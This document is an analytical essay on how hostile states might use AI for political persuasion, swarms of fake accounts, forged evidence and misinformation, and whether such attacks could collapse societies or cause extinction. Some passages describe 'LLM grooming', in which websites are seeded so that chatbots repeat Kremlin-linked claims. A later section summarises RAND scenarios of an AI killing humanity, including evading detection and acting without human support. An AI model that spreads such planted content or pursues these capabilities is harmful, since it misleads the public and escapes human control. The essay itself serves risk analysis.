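In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, AI asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. It raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the petition, while opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported it. A hostile state might therefore gain more by getting its existing sympathisers to act than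 by trying to change opinions.

The team that tested the debaters also had AI compete with professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The experiments did not test whether AI could persuade people to do anything much harder than signing a petition or giving away a few pence, such as joining a riot or refusing to fight.

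### Simulating a crowd

People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. Repetition also makes a claim feel more likely to be true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes older campaigns that exploited these tendencies by posting the same text repeatedly. Platforms can catch such campaigns by looking for accounts that behave too much alike. A language model can give each account its own wording and personality, so the accounts look like separate people who happen to agree.

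*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to African countries, distinguishes these swarms from simple automated accounts and from fake personas that humans still largely direct. According to the paper, nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

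The usual comparison is Russia's interference in the American election of 2016. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, employed about 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Its posts reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. Schroeder and colleagues note that on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the Russians also wanted to spread distrust, so the operation might have achieved something even if it changed no votes.

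AI would let a much smaller staff produce the same number of posts. It would not necessarily help the posts reach more people, since a hundred times as many posts achieve little if the same 1 per cent of users keep seeing them. A swarm of AI-run accounts that joined ordinary online communities and made friends there might reach more people, but this is a prediction.

States already use AI to run fake personas. In an operation OpenAI called "Sneer Review", Chinese operatives used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party. They then had it write a long article claiming there was a widespread backlash against the game, according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025). Wang says in *Generative Propaganda Explained* that in early 2025 Taiwan's National Security Bureau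 reportedly found over half a million China-linked posts that were manipulated or AI-generated. This count does not measure how many people read the posts.

In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, says AI has also lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell such services. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, covert operations were reportedly using AI by 2026 to hold text conversations with members of the public. Their sources include a September 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic.

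Reports from AI companies probably miss many influence operations, because a company can only see what people do with its own models. If a state runs an open model on its own computers, that activity does not appear in OpenAI's or Anthropic's records. But the companies know much more than outsiders about the operations they do catch. When OpenAI described Sneer Review and similar campaigns in 2025, its lead investigator said AI had not generally brought them more engagement from real people.

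No published experiment in this literature has measured how a real AI swarm affects people's beliefs or behaviour. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms they predict are conditional and depend partly on how platforms choose which posts to promote.

### Planting material in chatbots

A state can also try to influence the chatbots that people consult. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites unconnected with the newspaper. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The sites have few human readers, awkward designs and many duplicate articles, so Schroeder and colleagues think their main audience is the software that collects text for large language models (LLMs). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet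 with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* calls this practice "LLM grooming", a term its writers coined.

Planted articles could reach a chatbot's users in two ways. A company might train a model on them, and the falsehoods could then persist until the company retrains the model. Or the chatbot might find the articles when it searches the web to answer a question. Falsehoods found this way are easier to correct, because the company can block the site from the chatbot's searches.

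Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat Kremlin-linked disinformation or refer to the websites that spread it. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* describes a March 2025 test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network, and they repeated the falsehoods in 33 per cent of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) sent 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots, using locations in Manchester and Bern. Only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation websites, according to a summary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

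The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap. NewsGuard asked about stories it already knew the network had spread, and its tests usually include some questions that assume the falsehood is true. This method is useful for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't give a good estimate of what an ordinary user will see. Both studies are small, and companies update their chatbots often. When the UTS author tried two of NewsGuard's prompts later in 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

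Alyukov and colleagues also dispute the explanation, because they think chatbots cite Kremlin-linked sites mostly when they find a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little. But a state can create a data void by inventing an event, since reliable sources will not have covered it. Lawfare describes Russian operations that spread such stories through fringe websites until chatbots pick them up. The disagreement therefore matters more for the remedy than for whether a state can do this. Reliable outlets can fill a data void by reporting on the false story, but only AI companies can filter their training data.

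These studies counted how often chatbots repeated planted claims, but did not test whether users believed the claims or acted on them. People who cannot spot a persuasive chatbot's false claims, like the participants in the debating experiments, would probably miss many planted ones too.

### Forging evidence and official messages

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but had invented journalists and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles word for word from other outlets. Then its operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a slant, for example against American support for Ukraine. The researchers could date the change because some articles still contained the model's notes about its instructions.

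Wack and colleagues compared 22,889 articles the site published before and after it began using AI. Daily output rose to 2.4 times that of the site's busier earlier period, and the range of topics widened. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as their budget, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

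Most of these articles were ordinary news with a slant. They made the site look real, which lent credibility to the more than a dozen invented stories it also published. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. AI mainly supplied cheap routine writing, which is consistent with interviews conducted in Taiwan and India for *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that attention to deceptive deepfakes has overshadowed other uses of AI and the efficiency it offers propagandists.

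A forged official message can work much faster than a fake newspaper. In March 2022, hackers put a deepfake on a Ukrainian television station's website in which Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. The video looked crude, the government had warned people to expect something like it, and Zelensky quickly posted a real video denying it. No unit is known to have surrendered. Feldman and colleagues note that a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly lowered share prices in May 2023.

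The Pentagon picture is evidence that forgery can affect behaviour, since traders or their software sold shares. It also shows how a forgery can do harm even if people don't believe it for long. A forged order only has to fool a soldier until he has obeyed it, whereas persuasion that fades within months is of little use in an election a year away. The evidence from DC Weekly is weaker on this point, because the survey measured how persuasive readers found the articles, and people who shared the yacht story may not have believed it.

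States made up stories long before they had AI. In 2014, according to Gateway Journalism Review, a Russian government-controlled channel claimed that Ukrainian soldiers had crucified a three-year-old boy. The channel's evidence was an interview with a woman who said she had seen it, but a state could now use AI to produce a fake video of the event.

### Making true evidence deniable

Once people know that video can be faked, someone caught on a real recording can call it a fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was made with AI, although thousands of people had been there. A government accused of a massacre could say the same about the footage. Governments can also deny real evidence without blaming AI, as Russia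 did in April 2022 when it called the evidence of its killings in Bucha staged.

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can regain support by calling a real scandal misinformation, in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in 2024. Participants learned of a real scandal, and some then saw the politician deny it. The denial won back some support when participants had only read about the scandal, but not when they had watched a video of it. The researchers collected their data before convincing AI video was common, so video may now be easier to deny.

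A state could also encourage this distrust on purpose. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome the exposure of their fake accounts, because people who learn of them may start to doubt real accounts as well. This broader effect on belief would be difficult to measure. Some distrust is also useful, since readers are often right to doubt an anonymous account. The survey experiments measured whether people would still support the politician, but not whether a denial changed how they voted or whether a government that denies an atrocity escapes punishment.

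### Why effects may be smaller outside experiments

In an experiment, the participant gets paid to pay attention. A state would first have to find people who are willing to discuss politics with a stranger or a chatbot for ten minutes. The average effect on a whole population is roughly:

change in the population = share who have the conversation × change among those people × fraction that lasts

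Suppose one adult in 50 had a conversation like those in the debating experiments. If these conversations immediately shifted participants' opinions by an average of 12.9 points, the national average would move by about a quarter of a point. Several months later, when 1.9 points of that shift remained, the national average would be 0.04 points from where it started. That could still matter in a very close vote, but it is far from controlling what a society believes.

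Chen and colleagues estimated that finding an audience for a chatbot costs $48 to $74 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. At those prices a state could persuade a million people for less than $75 million, but only if it could find enough people for the chatbot to talk to. Chen and colleagues thought finding them was the main obstacle, and judged that ordinary advertising was much easier to expand.

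In the experiments, participants heard one persuader argue one side, but in an election or a war people would also hear from parties, newspapers and relatives, some of whom they already trust. The targeted government can use AI too, and platforms can delete fake accounts. These defences vary in strength. Axios reported in August 2025 that the Trump administration had cut the offices at the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA that shared information about foreign influence operations with private companies. Warning people that they are talking to a machine may not help much, since Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot that said it was AI was as persuasive as one that said it was human.

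A state that controlled a popular chatbot would have much less trouble finding an audience. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds a model can decide which positions it will argue for. The effects of many conversations might also add up, though their study did not test this. China has the most obvious opportunity, since people abroad use chatbots made by Chinese companies. DeepSeek's chatbot has refused to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, so Chinese censorship already limits what some foreign users can learn from it.

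## Whether corrupted information could bring a society down

The argument that corrupted information could destroy a society has four premises:

1. A large society needs some shared and reliable knowledge.
2. AI gives a hostile state the means to destroy that knowledge.
3. Without it, people cannot coordinate on matters that keep them alive.
4. A society that cannot coordinate on such matters collapses.

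Large societies need shared knowledge, but less than one might think. Shopkeepers have to accept the same money and soldiers have to know whose orders are genuine, but neither has to agree with their neighbours about vaccines. Medieval kingdoms lasted for centuries although nearly everyone in them was wrong about what causes disease. Much of the knowledge that keeps a modern country running also travels through channels the public never sees, so propaganda on social media does not change the readings on a power company's meters or the balances in a bank's ledger. An attacker would have to break into the computers or deceive the staff to corrupt these records.

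Officials who rely on false information can do terrible harm. In 1958 local officials in China reported a grain harvest of about 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was around 200 million. The government took grain from the villages as if the reports were true, and perhaps 30 million people starved in the famine that followed, though estimates vary widely. The false reports were only part of the cause, since the government had also forced farmers into communes and punished people who told the truth. The famine is evidence that a badly informed society can fail at something as vital as feeding its people without collapsing, since the Communist Party kept control of the country and still governs it.

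### Epistemic security

Researchers call a society's protection against this kind of failure epistemic security. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines an epistemically secure society as one that reliably averts threats to the ways it produces, distributes, acquires and assesses reliable information. Because the definition concerns these processes rather than whether people's beliefs are true, a town that believed every rumour would be insecure even if all the rumours happened to be correct.

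Seger and colleagues describe four weaknesses of societies with modern communications. Adversaries and people who spread falsehoods by mistake can more easily interfere with how others make decisions. There is so much information that essential messages may not reach everyone who needs them. Closed communities reject any challenge to their views, and it is hard to judge whether a source is trustworthy. A hostile state can exploit all four weaknesses, but most would exist without one. As CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* explains, people are less likely to act together if they disagree about what the crisis is or whether a proposed response will work.

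If a society lost its epistemic security, people in a pandemic could not tell real health advice from forged advice, and many would ignore both. This happened in a mild form during COVID-19. KFF, an American health research organisation, estimated that vaccination would have prevented about 234,000 of the COVID deaths in the United States between June 2021 and March 2022. Misinformation was only one reason people were unvaccinated. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used hundreds of fake accounts to discredit China's vaccine in the Philippines when few other vaccines were available there. Nobody has measured how many people refused the vaccine as a result.

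A bank run is a more dangerous case, because a false belief that a bank will fail can cause it to fail. Suppose a bank owes its depositors £100 million and has £20 million in cash and £85 million in loans, so it can cover its debts. If it has to sell loans quickly, it gets only 80 per cent of their value. Once depositors have withdrawn more than £40 million, the losses on these sales leave the bank owing more than it has. A depositor who knows that a rumour is false may still be wise to withdraw her money if she expects others to believe it.

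*Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes an imagined attack of this kind on Britain, which experts developed at workshops held by the think tank Demos and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. Hostile states spend months spreading exaggerated stories about the banks. Small but real thefts from accounts then come to light, and the attackers present them as evidence of a cover-up. Deepfakes of trusted people in finance add to the panic, and banking apps fail as customers rush to move their money. When one bank needs emergency help from the Treasury, people take it as proof that the system is collapsing.

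Parts of this scenario have happened. In 2019 false rumours on WhatsApp led customers of Metro Bank to withdraw money, although the bank was solvent. The rumours seemed credible because its share price had fallen. But the panic did not spread to the whole banking system, and governments have strong defences against bank runs. They insure most deposits, and a central bank can lend to a solvent bank for as long as the run lasts. These defences work less well if people do not believe official promises, and Seger reports that only 43 per cent of Britons consider their government trustworthy. The scenario shows how a financial crisis might unfold, but the workshops did not estimate how likely it was.

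An election depends on the losers accepting that they lost. After the American presidential election of 2020, Donald Trump falsely claimed that he had won, and polls found that most Republican voters doubted the result. On 6 January 2021 his supporters broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying it. Congress was still able to certify the result that night because the courts and the states had their own records and procedures, which did not depend on the whole public agreeing. The false claim came from a sitting president, who had far more attention and trust among his supporters than a foreign state could expect. If the courts or the army had also split over who won, the country might have faced a civil war.

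### The case against alarm about misinformation

In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were exaggerated. They said that demand limited how much misinformation people consumed. There was already far more false content online than anyone read, so producing more would have little effect. Most people see little misinformation, and those who see a lot tend to be a small group who distrust institutions and go looking for it. More realistic fakes would also make little difference, because crude ones already satisfy people who want to believe them. They also doubted that messages tailored to individuals would be much more persuasive.

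Evidence from before the AI boom supports the point about demand. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that fake news made up 0.15 per cent of Americans' daily media consumption, counting television as well as the internet. Elections since then have mostly fitted the sceptics' account. Meta said that AI-generated content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections in 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from that year's elections and found that half were not meant to deceive and that most of the rest would have been cheap to make without AI. In September 2025 Moldova's pro-European government kept its parliamentary majority despite a large Russian campaign of propaganda and vote-buying.

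One reply is that counting false stories misses much of what misleads people. Allen and two colleagues published a second study in 2024, on vaccine content that Americans saw on Facebook in early 2021. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced people's intention to get vaccinated by about 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged posts that raised doubts about vaccines reduced it by about 2.3 points, 46 times as much, mainly because far more people saw them. Many were true reports with misleading headlines, such as one about a doctor who died two weeks after his injection. A state could therefore do more harm by promoting accurate but misleading stories than by inventing false ones.

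Another reply is that a campaign can disrupt an election even if nobody proves it changed many votes. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court cancelled the presidential election after a little-known candidate, Călin Georgescu, won the first round. Intelligence documents described a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok and suggested that a foreign state was involved. The public never saw good evidence of how many votes the campaign had won him, so many Romanians regarded the cancellation as the real attack on democracy. The country voted again in May 2025 and accepted the result.

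The sceptics' argument could also become out of date. Most of the election evidence predates the persuasive systems of 2026, and people who ask a chatbot for facts can receive misinformation without looking for it. Seger gives a different reason for concern in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (2023), one that holds even if the information ecosystem does not get worse. She argues that societies need more and more epistemic security because they face risks that demand ever better coordination. A level that was enough for an ordinary flu season might be too low for a fast and deadly pandemic.

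The sceptics have the stronger argument about whole societies, because there is no evidence that AI could destroy most of what a population reliably knows. Their argument is weaker on single questions, such as whether a vaccine is safe, where misleading information has measurably changed what people intend to do.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

People who think propaganda can destroy a society often cite Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a Rwandan station that called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. Its broadcasts referred to Tutsi as "cockroaches" and made clear that the government would not punish anyone who killed them.

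In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) tried to measure how much of the violence RTLM caused. Rwanda's hills blocked the station's signal in some villages but not in others nearby, so reception had little to do with ethnic hatred. He used software to predict each village's reception from the terrain, then compared it with the number of people local courts later prosecuted for violent crimes in that village. The prosecutions covered about 77,000 people he classed as militia members and 432,000 others. These figures include accomplices and people accused of torture, which may be why their total far exceeds Straus's estimate of 200,000 participants.

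An increase of one standard deviation in reception, a typical difference between villages, was associated with 12 to 13 per cent more participation. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect, so the content of the broadcasts seems to have mattered. The effect was weaker where more people had been to primary school. Militia violence also rose in villages within ten kilometres of villages with good reception, probably because men who heard the broadcasts went there and recruited others. Most of the effect on militia violence came from this spread between villages. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that RTLM caused about 51,000 people to take part, 9.9 per cent of all participants, and accounted for 29 per cent of militia participation.

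If deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions, RTLM caused about 50,000 of them, but he calls this assumption speculative. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the organisers would have spread their message another way without a radio station.

Straus had already argued, in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), that RTLM was not a main cause of the genocide. Most of the 210 convicted perpetrators he interviewed said that people they knew had recruited them face to face. The most extreme broadcasts also came after most of the killing. Straus did find that radio coordinated leaders, encouraged some of the most committed killers and strengthened the connection between violence and authority. In the 2019 version of his article, he called these effects "marginal and conditional". The two findings are compatible. A commenter on Good Authority's *Rhetoric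 and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* pointed out that comparing villages cannot disprove Straus's claim that the broadcasts mattered only because violence was already under way.

In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) objected that reception in a village is a poor measure of who listened. Rwandans listened in bars, at work and in one another's houses, and passed on what they heard. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then told others the news. Rwandans may also have carried radios into the fields, as people in Zambia and Kenya sometimes did. Danning also tested how well Yanagizawa-Drott's model could pick the more violent of two villages. It was right 64.4 per cent of the time with the reception data and 64.5 per cent without.

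This makes the estimate less certain, but does not show that it is too high. If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, exposure differed less between villages than the data suggest, and the comparison would probably understate RTLM's effect. The prediction test is also hard for a modest cause to pass. Violence varied greatly between villages for many reasons, so something that raised it by a tenth might hardly improve predictions.

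Even by the highest of these estimates, most of the genocide had other causes. RTLM also had advantages a foreign propagandist would lack, since it spoke for a government that had armed militias and could promise killers that nobody would punish them. But the effect on neighbouring villages suggests that the number of people a message reaches can be a poor guide to how much violence it causes. A foreign state that persuaded a few armed leaders might cause much more violence than one that slightly changed the opinions of millions.

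### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine has faced one of the heaviest information campaigns of any country at war, and its society has held together. Russia has spread false stories through fake news sites, social media and Telegram channels, and the forged surrender video of March 2022 was one of many fakes. It has also attacked communications networks. In December 2023 hackers shut down Kyivstar, a mobile operator with about 24 million customers, for several days. Ukraine's army kept fighting, its banks stayed open and its trains kept running.

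According to the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, the share of Ukrainians who trusted President Zelensky rose from 37 per cent in February 2022 to 90 per cent that May. It fell to 52 per cent by the end of 2024, and more people became willing to give up territory for peace. Russian propaganda may have contributed, but so did years of losses, and it is hard to tell from surveys how much each mattered.

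Ukraine was unusually well prepared. It had faced Russian propaganda since 2014, blocked Russian social networks in 2017 and closed three pro-Russian television channels a year before the invasion. The invasion made Russian claims of friendship hard to believe. A country whose enemy stayed hidden might be much easier to divide. But Ukrainian society has coordinated on defence, food and electricity for years while a powerful state tried to confuse it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such attacks lead directly to collapse.

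### Direct collapse, or a weaker response to other dangers

An information attack could lead to catastrophe by destroying a society directly, by weakening its response to some other danger, or by misleading people in a nuclear crisis. The evidence is best for the second, because false information weakened the response to COVID-19 on a limited scale. None of the three could cause extinction alone, because false beliefs kill people only through something else, such as disease, hunger or weapons. An attacker would have to stop communities that speak thousands of languages from noticing what they needed to survive, including some that grow their own food and hear little foreign news.

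A few writers believe that information attacks could be an existential threat on their own. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Herbert Lin, a cyber policy specialist at Stanford University, who warned in 2019 of a world in which truth no longer has meaning. Such a world might be a permanent dystopia, but people in it would not necessarily starve. Lin's warning is a reasoned prediction and does not show that any society has ever collapsed this way.

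Disorder started by falsehoods has usually been local and short. In July 2024, after a 17-year-old murdered three girls in the English town of Southport, false claims about his identity helped start riots across England. The police regained control within about ten days. To cause collapse directly, an attacker would have to create disorder in most countries at once and keep it going until farms, ports and power stations stopped working. The attacker would also have to protect its own people, who depend on the same world trade and see many of the same falsehoods.

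Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make the more modest claim that a damaged information ecosystem is a risk factor, particularly for dangers whose severity depends on how the public behaves. They give two main mechanisms. People may not follow measures such as quarantine if they do not trust the authorities, and polarised politicians may refuse the compromises needed to pass important laws. *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (2022), an article in The Star by one of the Turing Institute report's authors, argues that an untrustworthy information ecosystem could prevent people from saving the world even if they knew how.

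A risk factor can only be as important as the dangers it makes worse. If other dangers carried a 2 per cent chance of a global catastrophe over some period, and information attacks raised that chance by a quarter, the attacks would add half a percentage point. Nobody knows the real figures. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call any conclusions from their diagram about the relative size of the effects "speculative at best". They tentatively suggest that tensions between states matter more than most of the other effects of AI, because those tensions affect more kinds of risk.

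The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops a similar idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms gradually make societies less able to recover from shocks. In her example, manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and insecure computer systems weaken the world for years, until cyberattacks on power grids set off a collapse.

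Accumulation helps explain how several attacks that each look survivable could be dangerous together. A country might withstand a bank run or a disputed election, but not both during a blackout. The theory is hard to test, because each crisis that a society survives could be evidence either of resilience or of damage that has not yet shown. Societies repair themselves between shocks. Romania held another election within months, and Britain tightened its bank rules after the 2008 crisis. Harm would accumulate only if it came faster than people could repair it. A state might try to cause this deliberately, but most of the harms Kasirzadeh describes need no single culprit, so they are largely a structural risk.

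### False information in a nuclear crisis

False information could cause mass death most quickly by helping to start a nuclear war. *Three Tweets to Midnight* (2020), a collection of essays edited by Harold Trinkunas, Herbert Lin and Benjamin Loehrke, examines how social media could make a nuclear crisis worse. A leader might believe a false report. Even a leader who didn't might face demands for retaliation from a public that did, or might post an angry message that the enemy mistook for a decision.

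In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, believed a false article claiming that Israel had threatened his country with a nuclear attack. He reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry answered that the story was entirely fictitious, and the matter ended there. The two countries were not in a crisis, so he had time to learn of his mistake.

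On 13 January 2018, during a period of high tension with North Korea, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent an alert to phones across the islands, warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. Many people hid or called their families to say goodbye. The governor knew within a few minutes that the alert was false, but was slow to say so on Twitter because he could not remember his login details. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

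The alert was a mistake, but it shows what a forged warning might do. The public believed it because it came through an official channel, while American commanders did not because their own sensors showed no missile. A forged alert would therefore be unlikely to make a state with good sensors fire back, though a state with poor sensors would find it harder to check a false report. An enemy that saw a country's whole population rushing to shelters could also conclude that the country was about to attack.

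During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, false reports spread widely in both countries. Indian television channels falsely announced that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi, and a deepfake showed a Pakistani general admitting the loss of two aircraft. Such stories can make it harder for a government to accept a ceasefire by convincing its public that it is winning. But both governments could ask their own forces what had happened, and senior officers used a military telephone line to agree to stop fighting. A forged voice on that line could do far more damage than a false report on television, though nobody is known to have tried it.

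## Why collapse is not yet extinction

Even a nuclear war that destroyed most of the world's governments and farming would leave very many people alive. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, imagines a disease that kills 99.99 per cent of humanity. More than 800,000 people would survive it, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. If "a few thousand" means 4,000, a further disaster would have to kill 99.5 per cent of the survivors to reduce humanity to that number.

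Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the question with funding from the Forethought Foundation, estimates a lower minimum of 100 to 1,000 people, which would provide enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth if the sexes were reasonably balanced. Even a smaller group might recover. She notes that 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although, unlike the last people on Earth, those 350 had neighbours to trade with.

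The table shows whether she thinks a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. The numbers of survivors are based on a population of 8.3 billion.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors | Chance of extinction, according to Rodriguez |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, with buildings and climate intact | 4.2 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90%, with heavy damage and a nuclear winter | 830 million | Very unlikely |
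| 99.99%, with heavy damage and a worse nuclear winter | 830,000 | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% | 83,000 | Below 50% |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 | Above 50% |

Rodriguez calls her work a first step, and parts of it rest on popular books and interviews. She has two main doubts about the case in which 99.99 per cent of people die. Later shocks might be more frequent or severe than she assumes, and groups of survivors might avoid one another, perhaps for fear of disease, and so remain too small to last. She expects survivors to live on stored food for between a year and a decade while they learn to farm, hunt and fish. Lost explorers have often failed at this. The Franklin expedition's more than 100 fit and well-supplied men all died in the Arctic in the 1840s, in a region where Inuit had hunted for centuries. But between one and two billion people today already grow their own food as subsistence farmers.

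Extinction would also require every group of survivors to die out. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about one in 3,000.

Rodriguez points out that this calculation treats the groups' fates as independent. If a single cause had a 10 per cent chance of killing every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 10 per cent, however many groups there were. A very long nuclear winter might kill them all, and so might an enemy that hunted the survivors.

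### Origin, spread and the final stage

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide any extinction into three stages. A catastrophe begins, it grows until it threatens civilisation worldwide, and it reaches the last survivors or leaves them unable to continue. People can stop it at each stage, by preventing it, by responding while it is still small, or by being resilient enough that somebody survives. The probability of extinction is therefore

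p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the catastrophe happens, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give no values for a war.

Governments have failed to prevent wars for thousands of years, so c is not small, and escalation to nuclear war could make g substantial. But evidence about either says little about e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe five ways a catastrophe could get through the final stage, and AI weapons fit some of them much better than others:

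- It is everywhere at once, like a poison spread through the whole atmosphere. Neither drones nor propaganda could do this.
- People carry it with them, as they do a disease. False stories spread this way too, but they do not kill anyone directly.
- Someone deliberately pursues everybody. Autonomous drones would be suited to this, and a pursuer could anticipate where people would hide.
- It ruins the environment for so long that survivors cannot feed themselves. A nuclear war might do this, but drones alone would not.
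- It destroys an ability that humanity needs in the long run. Survivors might never rebuild, and a later disaster that an advanced society could have avoided might kill them.

One of their examples is a conventional proxy war that escalates to nuclear war and causes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The path from AI weapons to extinction resembles this more than a drone attack on every living person. Extinction could take hundreds or thousands of years, and the state that started the war would have disappeared long before then.

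### RAND's three cases

In May 2025, a small RAND team led by Vermeer published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, an attempt to describe in detail how AI could kill everyone. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They examined three methods, asking only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

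They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Vermeer says that even if an AI fired all the warheads in the world, more than 12,000 of them, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

Accounts differ on whether engineered disease could cause extinction. In Scientific American, Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The RAND report is more cautious, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which says the researchers could not determine whether extinction was likely but could not rule it out. In both accounts, the main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the attacker would have to reach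 them by other means.

The third method was to change the climate deliberately by making large amounts of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide. The researchers concluded that this could make the Earth uninhabitable, which they called a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis. But they could not say what AI would contribute, and whoever tried it would have to hide an enormous industrial effort from the rest of the world.

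In all three cases, the researchers found extinction implausible unless somebody was deliberately seeking it. A state that only wanted to destroy an enemy or carry out a deterrent threat would not meet this condition. The study is good evidence that these three methods are difficult, but weaker evidence about AI in general, because an attacker might find a method the researchers did not examine.

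### What a hostile state has and what it lacks

The researchers concluded that an AI would need each of four capabilities to cause extinction. The same list can apply to a government with nuclear weapons, though the researchers were not writing about states.

| What the attacker needs | Does a nuclear-armed state have it? |
|---|---|
| The aim of killing everyone | No government is known to have had it |
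| Control of the physical systems that would do the killing | Yes for its own weapons and factories, but not for other countries' |
| The ability to get people's help and avoid detection | Partly, since it can pay, command and deceive its staff |
| The ability to continue without human support | No, because its soldiers, engineers and suppliers are people |

A state has far more physical control and human help than an AI does. It already owns missiles, and it can keep large projects secret for years. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. A plan to cause extinction would be harder to keep secret, because the state would have to hide it even from most of the people working on it.

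The need for human support would create a dilemma for any state that wanted extinction. If its own society collapsed with the others, it would soon run out of the fuel, spare parts and crews it needed to search for survivors. If its society stayed intact, it would eventually have to kill its own surviving citizens, who would number in the millions and include the people carrying out the killing.

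Machines might one day remove this dilemma. In a paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving AI-enabled adversaries. But robots and drones also need electricity, repairs and computers. In its extinction study, RAND expected the infrastructure that AI depends on to shut down once enough people had died.

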